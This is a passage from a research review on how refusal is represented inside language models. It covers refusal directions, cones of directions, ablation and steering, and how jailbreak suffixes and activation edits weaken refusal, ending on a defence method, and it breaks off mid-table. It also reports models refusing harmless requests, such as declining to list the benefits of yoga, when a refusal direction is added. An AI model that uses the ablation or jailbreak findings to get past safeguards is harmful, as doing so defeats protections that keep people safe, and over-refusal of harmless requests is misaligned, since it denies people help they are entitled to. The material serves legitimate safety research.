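The comparison with base models suggests that post-training mainly adds the decision to refuse. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their tuned versions. They examined the two parts of each transformer layer separately. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small network, processes each position on its own. Both add their results to the residual stream.

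To measure recognition, they trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests using what each part adds. To measure the decision, they converted activations into scores for output tokens and compared words of refusal with words of compliance:

$$S(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_r(h)} \;-\; \log \sum_{c \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $z_k(h)$ is the score of token $k$ given the activation $h$. The rise in $S$ when a part adds its result shows how much that part pushes the model towards refusing. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average rise for harmless requests from the average rise for harmful ones.

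The probes did not become systematically more accurate after post-training. The MLPs' push towards refusal grew in all 18 pairs, and the median share of that push from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Changing the output of attention in earlier layers changed the refusal score, and restoring the original MLP outputs in later layers removed much of the effect. This suggests that attention brings in information about harm and the MLPs turn it into a refusal.

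The evidence that refusal grew is stronger than the evidence that recognition did not improve. Maruyama and Pace found that probes can score highly even on untrained networks, so a steady score is weak evidence that recognition stayed the same. The main comparison gave the tuned models a chat format and the base models plain text, but refusal also grew in all six pairs that Weng and colleagues tested with identical inputs and positions.

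The push towards refusal is also brief. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that reason before answering, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the push from the MLPs stayed weak until it surged just before the answer. With reasoning turned off, a similar surge appeared at the start of the answer.

### Moral content turns, refusal appears

Reblitz-Richardson tracked both kinds of signal through the training of OLMo-3-7B. To represent moral content, the study computed the difference in means between morally loaded and neutral texts for each of three sources (short stories, fables and everyday judgments). The resulting directions span what the study calls the moral subspace.

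This subspace formed early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine similarity to the subspace at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and it later reached 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40°, to a cosine similarity of 0.757 with the base model's version, and preference training and reinforcement learning barely moved it further. A related count of the dimensions that carry moral content stayed at five throughout, so fine-tuning changed the directions that carry this content without reducing their number.

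Harm directions show similar turns. Maruyama and Pace found a pronounced shift at the same stage of training in the same model. The pattern was nearly the same for every category of harm, which suggests a general reorganisation of the activations. In Llorente-Saguer's smaller models, the harm direction turned by 17° to 39° between the base and tuned versions of three families. In Gemma-3 it turned by 73°, and the base model's direction performed much worse on the tuned model, but a direction fitted to the tuned model still had an AUROC above 0.969. A researcher who tested only the base model's direction might wrongly conclude that training had destroyed the signal.

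The refusal direction changed far more. Its cosine with the base model's precursor was 0.155, and noise can't explain such a low value, since estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its own final form while its cosine with the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so pretraining was not slowly moving towards that direction.

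Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this 0.155 with the 0.999 for moral content, but the 0.999 measures stability within pretraining. The comparable figure is 0.757, which is also measured between the base model and a tuned one. The gap is still wide enough to support the conclusion that post-training builds most of the refusal direction. But part of the gap may come from measuring at the decision token, which probably has no settled role in base models because they have seen little text in chat format.

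The low variance along the refusal direction also arose during post-training. The direction's precursor ranked at about the 37th percentile of directions by variance, while the final direction is in the lowest tenth.

### A narrow position for every prompt

Participation ratios at the decision token are low in all four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined. The table lists them alongside the ratios for the text itself. The samples contained 240 texts per model, except for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, which had 128.

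| Model | Decision token | Last token of the text | Average over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | not reported | not reported |

The figures vary with the sample and the method. An earlier sample gave 10.2 at Llama's decision token and at least 33 for averages over the text in all three models with results. Rescaling every number in the activation to the same variance raises the ratio for GPT-OSS to 12.8. But the decision token is clearly narrower than the text in all three models.

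To check that small samples did not produce this result, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, shuffled each number independently across the texts. This preserves each number's variance but destroys its correlations with the others. The real ratios at the decision token were only 4% to 8% of the shuffled ones. The paper also shows that raw ratios can be very misleading. In one set of measurements on text, a few numbers with enormous values brought the ratio down to 1.0 in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama, but after rescaling, the ratios were 39 and 89.

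The prompt format is a simpler explanation for the narrow cloud of activations at the decision token than compression by refusal training. The decision token and the markers just before it are the same in every prompt, so activations there can differ only through what attention brings from earlier tokens. Activations inside the text also differ because the words do. We should therefore expect a narrow cloud at the decision token for recipes and poems as well as for requests about fraud.

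The published ratios cannot separate these explanations. Each one describes a whole sample of texts, with no separate figures for harmful and harmless requests, and Reblitz-Richardson did not measure the ratio at the base model's decision token. A comparison that could settle the matter would track both kinds of request before and after refusal training and compute

$$C = \frac{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{after}}(\text{harmful}) \,/\, \mathrm{PR}_{\text{before}}(\text{harmful})}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{after}}(\text{harmless}) \,/\, \mathrm{PR}_{\text{before}}(\text{harmless})}.$$

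If the participation ratio fell from 20 to 10 for both harmful and harmless requests, $C$ would be 1 and the narrowing would not be specific to refusal. If it fell from 20 to 5 for harmful requests and to 10 for harmless ones, $C$ would be 0.5, which would be evidence of compression.

A plain base model is a poor starting point for this test, because learning the chat format may itself reduce the number of dimensions that representations span at the decision token. The best comparison would be between two copies of one base model trained on the same conversations, with the refusals removed from one copy's training data. Released checkpoints rarely allow this, since supervised fine-tuning usually teaches the chat format and refusal together.

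### Swapping slices between matched requests

A narrow position also makes it hard to tell what information reaches the decision. One common method measures how much of a direction's length lies inside a subspace. If a moral direction is left out when the moral subspace is built, it should still lie mostly inside that subspace, and more so than a random direction. At OLMo-3's decision token, such directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions scored up to about 0.56. The method can't detect moral content there even when it is present, so a low score for the refusal direction is weak evidence that the direction lacks moral content.

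Reblitz-Richardson therefore ran a causal test on OLMo-3, using pairs of requests that match in form but differ in harm, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly. The test replaces part of the model's internal state for one request with the corresponding part from the other. It then measures how far the activation at the decision token moves along the refusal direction and along a judgment direction, which separates moral approval from disapproval.

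The experiment then repeats the swap with only a slice of the state, namely the part that lies along the $k$ leading directions of moral content. The share of the effect that survives is

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of swapping only the } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of swapping everything}}.$$

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on judgment |
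|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping 16 still left 76% of the effect on refusal unaccounted for. A single harm direction accounted for 33%, at least as much as all 16 moral directions together, and random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a simple harm signal and not on most of the moral content that the model uses for judgment.

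The numbers do not fully support the first half of that conclusion. If one harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, about two-thirds must come from something else. That could include the topic, the wording or other information about harm, since harmful content can also be represented outside the moral subspace. The result is better evidence that refusal does not draw broadly on moral content than that it depends on one dimension of harm.

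The test also covers only 42 pairs in one model. The 95% interval for the refusal share at 16 directions runs from 0.13 to 0.41, which puts between 59% and 87% of the effect outside those directions. The restricted effects on refusal and judgment differed by 0.21, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. In a related test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most serious requests, so the experiment mostly tracks movement along a direction, not actual refusals.

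### Two models that break the pattern

Llama-3.1-8B does not fit this account. At layer 12, swapping only moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while the single harm direction reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Refusal therefore seems to depend on much broader content in Llama than in OLMo-3. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while random removals of the same size had almost no effect.

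The contrast between the models depends partly on the layer. At layer 12, the figures for OLMo-3 were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgment, a much smaller gap than in the main test at layer 16. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. Moral content accounted for 54% of the effect on refusal and the harm direction for 38%, but the 19 usable pairs were too few to show whether refusal drew on less than judgment did.

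GPT-OSS-20B is a different kind of exception. Its decision token is about as narrow as those of the other models, but Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose removal stopped it from refusing. Removing the direction measured at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing one from the last token of the model's reasoning reversed none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the replies incoherent.

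GPT-OSS's reasoning can change whether it refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that described seven harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven. Its refusals may therefore depend on information spread over many tokens of reasoning, even though the activations at the decision token vary in only about nine dimensions.

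## How many directions control refusal?

In most open chat models tested, a single direction is enough to switch refusal of harmful requests on or off. Many other directions can do the same, however, and removing one doesn't always stop every refusal. Papers that report one refusal direction and papers that report several mostly agree on the facts but measure different things: how many directions are enough to control refusal, how many must be removed before refusals stop, and how many have such effects.

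### One direction in 13 models

The claim that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and few of 100 harmless ones. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered refusal rates on the harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, then declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

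A broken model would also stop refusing, so it matters whether removing the direction damaged other abilities. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error after the removal. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The direction is therefore fairly, but not perfectly, specific to refusal.

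The effect of removing the direction varied with the model and the system prompt. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the three Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to between 61% and 80% after the removal when they had no system prompt. With their standard system prompt, which includes safety instructions, they gave harmful answers to between 4% and 23%. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. Some refusals in Llama 2 therefore seem to depend on more than this one direction.

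Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They chose the most effective of many candidate vectors, so the result shows that at least one direction controls refusal but doesn't rule out others. They also leave open whether that direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for vectors that induce refusal when added, and that suppress it when removed without changing answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means or better, and the drop in TruthfulQA performance was about 40% smaller on average, so the difference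 in means, though convenient, is not necessarily the best refusal direction.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every mixture of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ in amounts that are zero or positive:

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\},$$

leaving out the case where all the amounts are zero. Negative amounts would push the model towards answering, so a cone covers only part of the subspace that its vectors span.

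All the tested models had cones of up to five dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone to check that the whole cone worked, not just its edges. The weakest of these directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. Smaller models may do worse because their activations contain fewer numbers (1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one). In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

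### How one can suffice when many exist

A toy model with two numbers in its activation, $x$ and $y$, shows how both findings can be true. Harmless requests are at (0, 0), harmful ones are at (4, 4), and the model refuses whenever $x+y$ is above 5. The difference in means points along the diagonal. To test a direction, we remove it from a harmful request's activation or add 6 units of it to a harmless one's.

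| Direction | $x+y$ for a harmful request after removal | $x+y$ for a harmless request after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (45° from the $x$ axis) | 0 | 8.5 |
| 20° from the $x$ axis | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| $x$ axis | 4 | 6 |
| $y$ axis | 4 | 6 |
| At right angles to the difference in means | 8 | 0 |

Every direction between the two axes passes both tests, because removing it brings the sum below 5 and adding it brings the sum above 5. The toy model therefore has a two-dimensional cone of infinitely many refusal directions, including two at right angles to each other, even though its decision depends only on the sum.

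*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of this for added vectors. Let $J$ be the Jacobian that relates small changes in an activation to changes in the model's output. To a linear approximation, adding $v$ or $v'$ has the same effect whenever $J(v-v')=0$, that is, whenever the difference between the two vectors doesn't affect the output. In the toy model, adding (6, 0), (0, 6) or (10, −4) gives the same sum. In a real model, if we measure only one number, such as a refusal score, the differences that don't affect it form a space with just one dimension fewer than the full activation space.

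Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding it. Suppose a direction has a cosine of $c$ with the diagonal in the toy model. Each unit we add contributes $c$ units of signal, so we can make up for poor alignment by adding more. Removing the direction takes away only a share $c^2$ of the signal, and removing it again has no further effect. With a cosine of 0.3, we need to add 3.3 times as much as we would with a perfectly aligned direction, while removal takes away only 9% of the signal.

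For perpendicular directions, these shares add up to at most 1, so at least one edge of a five-dimensional cone would remove no more than a fifth of the signal. This may partly explain why the cones weaken as they gain dimensions. It is only a rough guide to real models, where experimenters usually remove a direction at many layers and the effects can compound.

The number of directions we have to remove to stop refusals depends on the model's decision rule. Suppose the toy model instead refuses when either $x$ or $y$ is above 3, and that half of the harmful requests are at (8, 0) and half at (0, 8). Their average is still (4, 4), so the difference in means is the same as before. Adding 6 units along either axis, or along the diagonal, still causes a refusal. But removing the diagonal moves a request from (8, 0) to (4, −4), where $x$ is still above 3, so the model still refuses. To stop all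 refusals, we have to remove both the $x$ and $y$ directions. We can't tell from the difference in means alone which of the two rules a model follows.

### Perpendicular directions that depend on each other

Finding several refusal directions at right angles does not show that the model has several refusal mechanisms. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and $v$ has length 1, removing $v$ from an activation $h$ leaves its component along $r$ unchanged:

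$$r^\top\!\left(h - v\,v^\top h\right) = r^\top h .$$

But this equation describes a single layer. A later layer may use what an earlier layer wrote along $v$ to compute what it adds along $r$. Removing $v$ would then weaken the component along $r$ from that later layer onward.

Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and removed each of the two in turn. Each removal weakened the other direction in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, under which removing one direction must not change the other's strength at any layer.

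Several directions in each tested model came close to this standard and still controlled refusal much better than random directions did. Later directions in the series were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several directions together suppressed more refusals than removing any one of them. Removing four or more also worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce this gain.

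Removing an independent direction makes the model refuse less, even though it barely changes the activations' alignment with the difference in means. This is the best evidence that refusal depends on more than one signal. A difference in means also cannot find an independent direction perpendicular to it, because harmful and harmless requests have the same average position along that direction at the layer where the means are computed.

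The evidence has weaknesses, though. The optimisation rewarded independence and measured it only at the last token of the prompt, so the directions may still interact at other positions. All the searches also used the same target replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues produced using the difference in means.

An optimised direction might also be one the model never uses on its own. To check this, researchers searched for input text that weakens one of the independent directions, and the resulting text got past refusal in 36% of cases. This shows that text can influence the direction. But the search also rewarded compliant answers directly, so we can't tell how much of the 36% came from weakening the direction.

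### Eleven kinds of refusal, one trade-off

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 sets of requests, including crime, hate speech, incomplete questions, tasks the model cannot perform, and questions that treat the model as a person. For each set, the researchers computed the difference in means between that set and requests a model should answer, using Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat.

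In Gemma, the directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine of 0.92. The crime direction had a cosine of 0.48 with the direction for impossible tasks and 0.40 with the direction for incomplete questions. Noise can't explain these gaps, since directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of request had average cosines of at least 0.95. Much of the variation is therefore between refusing harmful requests and declining for other reasons. The directions for the six sets of requests concerned with safety or content policy had cosines between 0.51 and 0.92 with one another.

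Adding any of the 11 directions at high strength made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. In Gemma, the refusal rates for both kinds of request were above 90% for every direction. This similarity alone would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because all directions look alike once a model refuses nearly everything.

The results at moderate strength are more informative. At one such strength, adding the direction for incomplete questions made Gemma refuse 92% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones, while the direction for unqualified professional advice made it refuse 98% and 82%. The directions differ in how strongly they act, but they reach similar trade-offs at different strengths. The direction for crime gave 98% and 66%, and the direction for questions that treat the model as a person gave 100% and 66% at twice the strength. In the toy model, directions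 at different angles to the diagonal would behave this way.

The directions also influence how the model refuses. When the researchers added the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, Gemma refused harmful requests by citing its own limitations, such as having no body. When they added the direction for crime, 88% of its refusals cited safety or ethics. The effect was less consistent in the other two models, which mostly cited safety even with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person.

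To explain the shared trade-off, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. In Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active for refused requests than for answered ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each set. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. The rest appeared in only some lists, and some of these corresponded to particular subjects or styles of refusal. This suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a core of features and that each kind adds some of its own. But the core may be smaller than the overlap suggests, because lists this long can include features that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones.

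Removing directions gave very different results. Removing a direction based on safety requests stopped all of Gemma's refusals in the sets for crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics. But Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of requests in the sets for incomplete, unanswerable and impossible requests and for questions that treat it as a person, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

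The researchers also removed each of the 11 directions in turn and tested the models on a mixture of all the sets. In Gemma, removing any one direction stopped at most 14% of refusals. The paper takes this as evidence that a direction from one kind of refusal doesn't transfer to others. But removing the hate speech direction stopped under 1% of refusals even on the seven sets that included hate speech, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain its weak effect. The results also depended heavily on the choice of examples. One selection of requests from a general safety dataset gave a direction whose removal stopped 2% of Gemma's refusals, while another selection from the same dataset gave one whose removal stopped 76%.

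Directions computed from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 46% of refusals on average in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. The paper's summary table lists 70% to 87% for these directions, but in its detailed results those figures are for other selections of requests. One direction can suppress many kinds of refusal, so they clearly share a component. The failures are weaker evidence of how many directions there are, because a poorly estimated direction would fail even if refusal depended on only one.

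### One main direction with several inputs

If several signals feed into one that triggers refusal, removing that one stops all refusals, while removing an input stops only the refusals that depend on it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found a similar arrangement in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained the model further to refuse disguised harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction or role-play. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to those after it, and ranked directions by how much the map changed them.

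With supervised training, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed to account for most of the change peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With preference training, that number kept rising through the last layer, which Pan and colleagues attribute to more varied replies in the training data.

Removing the dominant direction in a later layer left the trained model unable to refuse. Removing one of the minor directions stopped the model from refusing one type of disguised request, but it still refused the others. That direction responded to text typical of the disguise, such as an imagined scene together with a cheerful promise to help, and not to the harm itself.

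Pan and colleagues also estimated how directions in one layer contribute to those in the next. In early layers, several directions contributed to the dominant one, while in later layers it mostly carried forward its value from the previous layer. When they suppressed most of the minor directions and left the dominant one alone, the model refused less. But the activations moved along the dominant direction away from those of harmless requests, so the suppression did not simply make harmful requests look harmless and may have disrupted the computation in some other way.

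Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already refuse many plainly harmful requests before this experiment, so the minor directions show what it learned about particular disguises. The original refusal training may have arranged its directions differently. The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B also don't fit a simple funnel, because removing them reduced refusals without weakening the difference in means.

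### Safety refusals and other refusals

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest answer on how many directions suffice. It calls a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if using more directions improves control up to $t$ directions but hardly improves it beyond that. This must hold both for adding the directions and for removing them, and replies must remain coherent.

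They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, and adding more brought little or no benefit. In Qwen, removing three or more directions made some replies incoherent.

Wang and colleagues computed directions in three ways from 200 differences between the activations of harmful and harmless requests. The first method averaged the differences. The second took their strongest direction, and the third, principal component analysis, did the same after subtracting the average. All three worked in Qwen, but only the two that keep the average worked in Llama. Wang and colleagues conclude that different directions can give similar control over refusal.

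The result in Llama only weakly supports that conclusion, because the two successful methods give nearly the same direction when a shared shift dominates. The third method subtracts the average, which discards the shift common to all harmful requests. Its failure therefore suggests that this shift controls refusal in Llama, and that the main way the differences vary does not.

Refusals that the model makes only because of an instruction behave differently from safety refusals. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Intervening on the directions for safety refusals did little to stop these refusals, but it still stopped refusals of harmful requests when the models were told to refuse only harmful ones.

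Wang and colleagues also looked for directions specific to refusals that a model gives because it was told to refuse, by comparing refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Removing them had little effect in Llama and damaged the replies in Qwen. Instructed refusals might sound much like safety refusals, so this shows that similar wording can come from different internal causes.

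This result does not show that refusal on instruction needs more than five directions. The directions for refusal on instruction came from activations at the end of complete replies, after the model had refused or answered, while those for safety refusals came from requests alone. Activations from before the reply might have yielded a single direction that works. With only two models and 50 questions per test, the evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ is more convincing than any exact count of directions.

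Neither model reasons at length before answering. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and also in Qwen 3, which does reason at length, but it is still unclear how these subspaces relate to those found by other methods. GPT-OSS-20B, another reasoning model, is the exception to Reblitz-Richardson's single-direction result. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless requests may also involve more dimensions.

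A model can also recognise a reason not to answer and still answer. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied questions with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated unanswerable maths and coding questions from answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.94. The models often answered the unanswerable questions anyway, and the direction's average cosine with the safety refusal direction was only 0.087.

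That cosine depends on how Du and Hu measured it. Before computing the recognition direction, they removed the 100 directions along which answerable questions vary most, to exclude topic and format. Without this step, the cosine averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case. The low overlap mostly predates instruction tuning, which changed the cosine by an average of 0.04 across six comparisons of base and tuned models.

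Adding the recognition direction to answerable questions made Mistral-7B more likely to treat them as invalid, and subtracting it from unanswerable ones had the opposite effect. Both changes were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than with random directions. But the models almost never used refusal language when they noticed a problem, so Du and Hu found a separate way of responding to invalid questions, not a second direction for refusing harmful ones.

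## Does a compact refusal signal make a model easier or harder to attack?

Attackers who can edit a model's activations or weights can remove a refusal signal more easily if it lies along one direction. When attackers can only write prompts, the effect of compactness depends on how far text can move the activations, and the evidence is mixed.

### A threshold and a margin

A simple threshold model can represent both sides of the argument. Suppose a language model refuses whenever an activation's position along a shared direction is above a threshold. A harmful request's margin is how far its activation lies above that threshold. An attack that lowers the activation's position along that direction by more than the margin makes the language model answer.

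Let the margins average 4 units and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. A push of size $d$ then flips a share

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-4}{s}\right)$$

of the requests, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Size of the push | Requests flipped, spread of 0.5 | Requests flipped, spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 31% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
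| 5 | 98% | 69% |

The tight cluster is much safer against a push of 3 and much less safe against a push of 5. The average push needed to flip a request is 4 in both cases, but the requests in the tight cluster all flip at about the same push, so a push that works on one will probably work on nearly all of them.

A larger margin makes refusal harder to attack, however widely the requests are spread. If the center of each cluster moved from 4 to 8 units above the threshold, an attack that shifted requests down by 5 units would push almost none of the tightly clustered ones below the threshold, and 7% of the widely spread ones. The large common shift that repeated refusals seem to produce could therefore protect a model, as long as the threshold doesn't move too.

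Compactness can also mean that refusal depends on only a few directions in the model's activations, however widely requests are spread along them. An attacker who can edit activations can remove those directions without working out how far to shift each request, and this can work even on the requests with the largest refusal margins. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that refusal should use several independent pathways, so that no single failure disables it.

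In the simple model, extra pathways make refusal harder to attack. Suppose there are $k$ signals at right angles to one another, each with a margin of 4, and any one of them is enough to cause a refusal. An attacker has to push all of them below their thresholds, and the shortest push that does so has a length of $4\sqrt{k}$, which is 5.7 for two signals and 8 for four. The protection therefore grows slowly against an attacker who can find every direction. An attacker who knows only one direction can't prevent the refusal, because the other signals still trigger it. Extra signals also give harmless requests more ways to set off a refusal.

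### Collapse and robustness in image classifiers

When Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020, they suggested that it helps networks resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors. Su, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023). They trained two standard image networks for 400 epochs each, long enough for the activations to collapse.

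Changes too small for a person to notice reduced these networks' accuracy to zero. The activations of the altered pictures moved from their own cluster to near the mean of a wrong class. Random noise of about the same size barely disturbed the clusters. This resembles the tight cluster in the margin example, which withstands small pushes but fails almost completely once a push is large enough.

Su and colleagues then trained networks on altered pictures to make the networks robust. Standard adversarial training again produced collapse, and the clusters for altered and unaltered pictures had the same centres. Another method, TRADES, also made the networks robust, but the measures of collapse, which are lower when collapse is stronger, stayed about ten times as high, and the symmetric arrangement never formed. Collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

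This is probably because collapse describes distances between activations, while robustness depends on how far a change in the input can move them. A tiny change in a picture can move a network's activation from one cluster to another. Similarly, in a language model, a wide margin offers little protection if a few words can move the activation by more than the margin.

Su and colleagues classified altered pictures by the nearest class mean in an early layer of the ordinary networks and got about 40% of them right, even though the full networks got all of them wrong. The early layer therefore still contained information about the true class that the final decision did not use.

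### Do different attacks weaken the same signal?

If refusal has one main weak point, different attacks should all act on it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They used four kinds of attack that change only the text of a request, including automated searches and human-written templates. For each attack, they measured how far it moved the average activation of the requests on which it succeeded. In all three models, the activations moved against the refusal direction far more than chance would explain.

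The researchers then repeated the attacks but reset each activation's position along the refusal direction to the average for the original harmful requests. The attacks almost stopped working.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reset might also block attacks that don't weaken the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. A useful control would apply the same reset to harmless questions. If the model refused those too, the test could not distinguish attacks that weaken the signal from attacks that bypass it.

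Yu and colleagues also report that a push along the refusal direction of one of the last few layers is close to the worst possible disturbance. But they compared it only with 99 random directions, and random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly affect refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to search for directions and found some that work as well or better.

Statistical evidence from other models supports the basic idea of a margin. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that add text to harmful requests in four open models. In three of them, the best predictor of success was how far the added text moved the activation against the refusal direction. In Vicuna-13B, the request's starting position along that direction mattered more. Movement in other directions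 mattered less, and its effect varied between models.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* comes closest to measuring the curve in the margin example. The experiment shifted a one-billion-parameter model's activations along the refusal direction by fixed amounts while the model replied to 3,212 disguised harmful requests. The model failed to refuse 48% of the time without a shift, 74% with a shift of two standard deviations against refusal, and 21% with an equal shift towards refusal. The standard deviation is calculated from positions along this direction across all the prompts in the study.

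Refusals in this model do not all fail at the same point. If position along this direction alone decided the outcome, and the disguised requests were spread as widely as the prompts overall, the two figures would be about 97% and 2%. The measured curve is so shallow that the spread would have to be nearly three times as wide to explain it. One reason is that the model chooses its words partly at random, so the same activation can lead to different replies. Other directions probably contribute too.

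### Steering for other purposes

If refusal depends heavily on one direction, developers might disrupt it when they change the model for unrelated reasons. For example, they can adjust a trait such as openness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by adding a steering vector to the model's activations. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how such vectors affect safety in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

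Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points or lowered them by up to 50. The changes were typically under 15 points for plain harmful requests and larger when Li and colleagues combined steering with simple text attacks. Some effects were hard to guess from the trait. For example, steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made attacks less successful.

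A vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better than its subject matter did. Under one type of attack, the cosine accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model. Judging from the reported statistics, each of these estimates rests on about nine vectors.

Li and colleagues then removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced steering's effect on attack success by only 15% to 25% on average in the five larger models, and by 11% in the smallest, which suggests that the removed part wasn't responsible for most of the effect. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other safety directions, or that later layers rebuild the missing part.

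The overlap therefore predicts which vectors are dangerous but does not explain most of the damage. This is evidence that steering can weaken refusal by accident, but it also suggests that refusal in these models depends on more than one direction. In the Qwen models, steering also affected mistaken refusals of harmless requests. A vector that pointed against the refusal direction reduced them, and one that pointed along it increased them.

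### Training a model to refuse without its main direction

Yu and colleagues used their analysis to build a defence, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). It fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests, but for a random share of the training examples it removes the refusal direction from the activations at every layer, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Since the direction moves as the weights change, the method recomputes it every few steps. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

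The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with continuous adversarial training, which disturbs the vectors for the input tokens instead. Each cell shows the average success rate of the four text attacks, followed by the success rate when the attacker removes the refusal direction.

| Further training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17%, 53% | 71%, 86% | 35%, 93% |
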